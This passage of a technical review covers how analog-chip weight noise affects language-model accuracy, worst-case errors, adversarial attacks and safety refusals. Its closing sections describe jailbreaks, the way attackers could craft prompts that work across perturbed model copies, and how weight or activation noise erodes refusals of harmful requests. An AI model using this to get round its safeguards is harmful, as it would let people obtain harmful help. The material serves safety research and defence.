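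For Gaussian weights, a noise level of 0.02 together with the bit flips gives an MVM error of about 9%, but real weights have outliers that increase the error. Karfakis and Gupta's rotations cut the ratio of the largest weight to the root-mean-square weight in Qwen3 1.7B by a factor of 2.9. That ratio is about 5 even in a Gaussian matrix of several million weights, so it was probably about 15 before the rotations. If a whole matrix shared one scale, a noise level of 0.02 would then cause an error of about 30%. Blocks of 64 by 64 confine each outlier's effect, so the real error is between 9% and 30%. The HaLoRA researchers' estimate for Llama 3.2 1B, 10% to 19% of an average weight, is also in this range, so 10% to 20% is a reasonable guess.

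Büchel and colleagues measured a signal-to-noise ratio of about 12 decibels for stored weights, which corresponds to an error of about 25%. The proportional noise that Feng and colleagues used corresponds to an error of 15%. None of the models in the table had noise-aware training, and the scores are for single answers.

| Model | Source | Test | Approximate MVM error | Exact hardware | Noisy | Share of score kept |
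|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | Wu and colleagues | MATH-500 | 10–20% | 51.5% | 11.4% | 22% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Wu and colleagues | MATH-500 | 10–20% | 74.0% | 19.0% | 26% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Wu and colleagues | MATH-500 | 10–20% | 15.8% | 7.6% | 48% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Büchel and colleagues | MATH-500 | 25% | 25.9% | 8.1% | 31% |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion) | Büchel and colleagues | MATH-500 | 25% | 35.2% | 18.3% | 52% |
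| Llama-3 8B | Feng and colleagues | GSM8K | 15% | 74.8% | 51.2% | 68% |

The larger models kept more of their scores, though Llama-3 8B also had the easier test. The two Qwen3 models, the only ones trained for long reasoning, kept the least. Such training could make a model more fragile, but the difference in starting scores is a simpler explanation. A model that solves only 16% of the problems without noise solves mostly the easiest ones, which it is most likely to still solve under noise, while Qwen3 1.7B starts with many hard problems it can lose. Even so, Qwen3 1.7B solved more problems under noise than Llama 3.2 1B did in either study.

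Feng, Zhou and colleagues simulated the larger Qwen3 8B with noise in its attention cache, which stores keys and values. They tested temperatures from 25 to 125 °C, which they map to noise levels from 0.1 to 0.5. Accuracy changed little at the low end and then dropped sharply, most of all on GSM8K and MATH-500, the two mathematics tests among the four. The smaller models showed the same pattern, but this noise affects only the cache, so these levels can't be used to judge how much error in the weights the model could tolerate.

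### Flipped bits in larger reasoning models

*Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (Wen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested larger reasoning models, but with weights damaged by random bit flips in digital memory. The three models, with 1.5, 7 and 8 billion weights, had learned to reason by distillation from DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. At each error rate, they attempted the 2024 problems from the AIME mathematics competition ten times.

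The models failed differently as the error rate rose. At the lowest rates, most of the damaged answers were fluent but contained contradictions, wrong derivations or loops. At intermediate rates, some answers mixed English with Chinese or stopped before the reasoning was complete. At the highest rates, the models wrote meaningless strings of tokens. Wen and colleagues call all of these failures hallucinations, though the word usually means stating false things as fact. Code generation, which they tested on other models, had almost no intermediate stage, and every damaged answer was meaningless above a rate of one flipped bit in a billion.

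These error rates are far below Wu and colleagues' 1% because the flips could hit any bit of a number, including the exponent. Flipping the top exponent bit of a weight of 0.028 turns it into about 10^37, which swamps every sum it enters. An analog device can't make an error of that size because its conductance has a maximum. Bit-flip rates therefore can't be converted into analog noise levels, and the rate at which these models collapsed doesn't predict how well they would work on an analog chip.

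Some of the larger models in this study started to lose accuracy at lower error rates than the smaller ones, whereas larger models have usually tolerated analog noise better. At one flip per 10 billion bits, a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights has about 11 flipped bits, and one with 1.5 billion has two or three, so the larger model has more chances of a disastrous flip.

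## What do average results hide about worst cases, adversarial inputs and safety behaviour?

Studies of noisy weights usually report an average over several error maps, but each chip has only one. The average doesn't show how badly the worst chips do, how chips respond to adversarial inputs, or whether every chip still refuses harmful requests.

### The spread between chips

In tests by Büchel and colleagues, noise-aware training raised Phi-3-mini's average on GSM8K from 58.5% to 71.4% and cut the standard deviation across chips from 8.1 points to 1.0. If the scores follow a Gaussian distribution, one chip in 100 would score below about 40% without this training and below about 69% with it. Training would therefore raise this one-in-100 threshold by about 29 points, compared with 13 for the average.

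These estimates are rough. With only ten maps, the true standard deviation could plausibly be between 5.6 and 14.8 points, which would put the untrained model's accuracy on a one-in-100 chip between 24% and 46%. Assuming a Gaussian may also make the estimates too optimistic, because accuracy tends to collapse once noise passes a certain level.

Engineers can avoid assuming a distribution by counting failures. They first define a failure, such as a score more than 5 points below clean accuracy. If a share p of all chips would fail, the chance that n simulated chips all pass is

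(1 − p)^n

With a failure rate of 1%, ten chips all pass about 90% of the time, so ten good results are almost no evidence against such a rate. To rule it out with 95% confidence, the chance of seeing no failures must be at most 5%:

0.99^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

That means testing 299 chips without a failure. For a small failure rate p, the number of chips needed is about 3/p. If one chip fails, the engineers need to test 473 chips in total to support the same claim.

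| Simulated chips, none failing | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 299 | 1% |

The first four rows match the numbers of repeats in Feng et al., Wu et al., Büchel et al., and Rasch et al.

Even testing 299 simulated chips bounds the failure rate only for the simulation, and real chips can be noisier or quieter overall than it assumes. *Variance-Aware Noisy Training* (2025) criticises ordinary noisy training for assuming that the noise level stays constant over time and across devices. Its method draws a random noise level around the expected value for each training image, then adds noise of that strength to the signals between layers.

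In *When Small Variations Become Big Failures*, Qin, Zheng and colleagues (2026) recommend reporting a low percentile of accuracy, such as the first percentile, which 99% of chips exceed. To raise it, they train with right-censored Gaussian noise, which replaces every random value above a limit with the limit itself. They argue that the extreme values of ordinary Gaussian noise can dominate training without helping the worst chips.

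### Searching for the worst small errors

Yan, Hu and Shi (2022), in *Computing-In-Memory Neural Network Accelerators for Safety-Critical Systems*, asked how much harm small weight errors could do in the worst case. They assumed that the programming circuit checks every device, so no weight is off by more than 0.03. They then used gradient descent, rather than random sampling, to search for the set of errors within that limit that caused the most wrong answers.

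The table compares the worst accuracy from 100,000 random error maps with the worst accuracy the search found. The last two columns give the search results for networks trained with random noise and for networks trained with worst-case errors.

| Network and test | Exact weights | Worst random map | Worst from search | Search, after noise-aware training | Search, after worst-case training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
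| LeNet, handwritten digits | 99.1% | 97.3% | 7.4% | 18.6% | 98.3% |
| ConvNet, CIFAR-10 | 85.3% | 60.1% | 4.3% | 63.7% | 67.1% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.1% | 88.8% | 0.0% | 32.8% | 34.8% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 65.2% | 25.3% | 0.0% | 3.6% | 7.4% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 69.8% | 44.0% | 0.0% | not tested | not tested |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 71.6% | 66.4% | 0.1% | not tested | not tested |

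Noise-aware training helped, but the larger networks still lost most of their accuracy. Training on worst-case errors worked well only for the simplest network. More precise programming also helped, but keeping worst-case accuracy within 5 percentage points of clean accuracy required lowering the limit on programming error from 0.03 to between 0.003 and 0.009. That would make programming extremely slow. For ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, even a limit of 0.001 left worst-case accuracy below 20%.

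The damaged networks also gave wrong answers with high confidence. With the worst weight errors, LeNet labelled most digits as a 1, and its average confidence was 90% when wrong and 47% when right. A system that flags low-confidence answers would therefore have missed most of the wrong ones.

These worst cases are extremely unlikely to occur by chance. The search picks the sign of every error so that all of them increase the loss, whereas random errors mostly cancel. In a network with N weights, the combined effect of the chosen errors is about 1.4 × √N standard deviations of the random effect, according to a first-order estimate. For ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights, this is roughly 4,600 standard deviations. The worst of 100,000 random maps is typically a little over 4 standard deviations from the average.

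An accuracy of zero is therefore a poor forecast for chips with independent errors. Qin and colleagues, including the three researchers behind the search, concede in a 2026 paper that such extreme cases may be exceedingly rare and hard to use as an engineering target. The worst random maps are more informative. In the worst of 100,000, ResNet-18 still lost 40 points on Tiny ImageNet. The searched cases matter more when errors are not independent, for instance if someone tampers with the stored weights.

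Yan and colleagues advise manufacturers to test the accuracy of every programmed chip instead of a sample. The advice is sound even if the worst cases found by search never occur, because the test measures the effect of each chip's actual weight errors. The test doesn't predict how the chip will drift, so someone would have to repeat it as the chip ages.

Another option is to program the most important weights more carefully. Qin and colleagues estimate how much an error in each weight would raise the loss, then check and correct the weights, starting with those whose errors would raise it most, until the network is accurate enough. They found that choosing weights by size or by layer was unreliable.

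*Targeted search shows that random-device testing underestimates worst-case error* (2026) also reports a gap between random tests and searches outside memory devices, in a simulated network that computes with waves. A mathematical guarantee would be better than either kind of test but is hard to obtain. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) proves that, for networks of ReLU units, deciding whether every allowed weight error is safe is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial conditions holds for all real numbers. No known method solves either problem efficiently in general, though particular networks may be easier.

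### Inputs made to fool the network

An adversarial input is one that someone has altered slightly to make a network answer wrongly, such as a photograph of a stop sign with small pixel changes that lead the network to label it as a speed sign. Lammie, Büchel and colleagues (2024), in *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing*, tested whether device noise makes such attacks harder. They ran a small image classifier on IBM's 64-tile phase-change chip and attacked it in three ways:

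- PGD follows the network's gradient to find small changes across the image that increase the loss.
- Square tries changes to square patches and keeps those that work, without using gradients.
- OnePixel does the same with one or a few pixels.

An attack succeeded if it changed a correct answer into a wrong one. All three attacks succeeded most often against the original network on exact hardware. Noise-aware training made the network harder to fool, a 4-bit digital version was harder still, and the analog chip was the hardest. The chip was also the least accurate on ordinary images, at 84.3%, compared with 88.4% for the original network.

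In this test, the attacker had a software model of the chip but not the chip itself. For the other versions, the attacker could prepare inputs on the exact network being attacked, so part of the chip's advantage could come from the attacker's imperfect copy. Lammie and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which the attacker had full access to the chip. They estimated the stored weights by measuring each tile's inputs and outputs, then calculated gradients on a software copy. These attacks fooled the chip more often than those prepared on the general model, but still less often than the same attacks fooled the digital version.

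An attack prepared on one analog chip is tailored to that chip's pattern of errors, so it should work less well on other chips. With a digital design, an input that fools one chip works on every copy.

In simulations where each type of noise lowered accuracy by 5%, noise at the tile outputs protected the network more than noise in the weights. The protection was the same whether the researchers drew the noise once or redrew it as the network ran, so it doesn't seem to depend on the chip giving a slightly different answer each time. Weaker noise, which lowered accuracy by 1% or 2.5%, gave much less protection.

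The attack success rate could also make noisy chips look more robust than they are, because it counts only images that the network classifies correctly without an attack. Noise probably removes some of the easiest images to attack from that count, which by itself could lower the rate by up to about 5 points. The researchers checked for a related effect by attacking one network at different stages of its training. As its accuracy rose from 64% to 88%, the success rates changed by only about 1 point.

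They also simulated RoBERTa on MNLI and found extra protection against an attack that rewrites the text. This evidence is weaker because some of the rewritten sentences hardly make sense, so an answer scored as wrong is not necessarily a mistake. For example, one question about visiting museums and historic sights became "Dodo want go see see sights and tour traditional, movie?"

### Does noise only hide the weakness?

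Noise can spoil the gradient that an attack follows without removing the inputs that fool the network. The attack then fails and the network looks robust, though a better attack could still succeed. *On the Noise Stability and Robustness of Adversarially Trained Networks on NVM Crossbars* (2021) describes earlier simulations that support this concern. In them, analog hardware gave substantial protection against attackers who knew nothing about it, but significantly less against attackers with access to it.

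The Square and OnePixel attacks use no gradients and still did worse against the chip, so spoiled gradients can't be the whole explanation. But these attacks have to compare the network's outputs before and after each change to the input, and fresh noise disturbs that comparison too. An attacker could run each input several times and average the outputs. The attacks in the study don't do this, so the results may overstate the protection. Lammie and colleagues also expect the protection to weaken as devices become more precise, so it isn't a dependable defence.

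Jailbreaks are prompts that trick a chat model into answering harmful requests. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that small random changes to a model's weights made existing jailbreaks much less successful. They warn that attackers could respond by designing prompts that work on both the original model and several altered copies.

### Refusals on noisy weights

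Chat models learn to refuse harmful requests late in training, in a stage that changes the weights only slightly, so noise might weaken refusals while leaving other abilities mostly intact. Büchel and colleagues tested this by adding simulated programming noise to the weights of Phi-3-mini and Llama 3.2 1B. They used XSTest, which contains harmful prompts that a model should refuse and harmless ones that only sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program). The table shows the share of each kind of prompt that the models refused, with the standard deviation over ten error maps.

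| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, exact | 82.0% | 18.4% |
| Phi-3-mini, noisy | 73.3 ± 6.7% | 11.4 ± 4.4% |
| Phi-3-mini, noise-trained, noisy | 80.7 ± 2.5% | 16.5 ± 3.1% |
| Llama, exact | 77.0% | 8.0% |
| Llama, noisy | 79.1 ± 8.7% | 11.4 ± 4.1% |
| Llama, noise-trained, exact | 88.5% | 16.4% |
| Llama, noise-trained, noisy | 87.5 ± 2.4% | 16.7 ± 4.3% |

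Noise raised the share of harmful prompts that Phi-3-mini answered from 18% to 26.7%. The model also refused fewer harmless prompts, so noise mostly made it more likely to answer any prompt and hardly affected its ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

Noise slightly raised Llama's average refusal rate on harmful prompts, from 77.0% to 79.1%, but with a standard deviation of 8.7 points. Assuming a Gaussian distribution, about one chip in 100 would refuse less than about 59% of harmful prompts. The same estimate for Phi-3-mini is about 58%. Noise-aware training raises these one-in-100 estimates to about 82% for Llama and 75% for Phi-3-mini. Part of Llama's gain comes from a general shift towards refusing, since the trained model refused twice as many harmless prompts even without noise.

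Peng and colleagues tested how weight errors affect refusals by giving 80 harmful prompts to four chat models, each with 7 or 8 billion weights. They shifted the weights in random directions by up to half the size of each layer's weights. Refusals held steady for small shifts and then collapsed almost in a single step, while the models' general abilities declined gradually. The researchers call the stable region a safety basin. Some models still wrote fluent text after they stopped refusing, so a test of general ability could miss the change.

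A shift of 0.25 on this scale causes an MVM error of about 25%, close to the error Büchel and colleagues measured for Phi-3-mini's weights. If some chips fall just inside the edge of the basin and others just outside, refusal rates should vary widely from chip to chip, as they did in both small models. This explanation is tentative because the studies used different models and prompts.

Testing a model's safety at its exact weights doesn't show how wide its basin is. On a larger set of 520 harmful prompts, each of the four original models complied with at most 2.5%, yet their basins differed in width and depth. A measure that combines width and depth by averaging safety over all the weight shifts was highest for Llama 3 8B and lowest for Vicuna 7B. Peng and colleagues averaged it over only three random directions per model, which is enough to rank the models but not to estimate how often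 a chip would fail.

Noise in a model's activations, the signals passed between its layers, can also weaken refusals. In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) disturbed the weights and activations of Llama 3 8B in separate tests, and both made the model comply with more harmful requests. On an analog chip, weight noise corresponds to programming errors, while activation noise is closer to noise at the tile outputs.

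Their remedy resembles noise-aware training. After ordinary safety training, they shift the weights slightly in a random direction and in its opposite, compare the loss on safety examples, and move the weights towards the side with the lower loss. They do this only in the layers where noise or rounding harms safety most, and report that a few steps make refusals more robust.

*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that another method, which restores a model's refusals after fine-tuning for a new task, widens the basin. Its tests also shifted the weights at random, so the gain should carry over at least partly to device noise. But the shifts had the same relative size in every layer, whereas programming noise is relatively stronger in layers with outlier weights.
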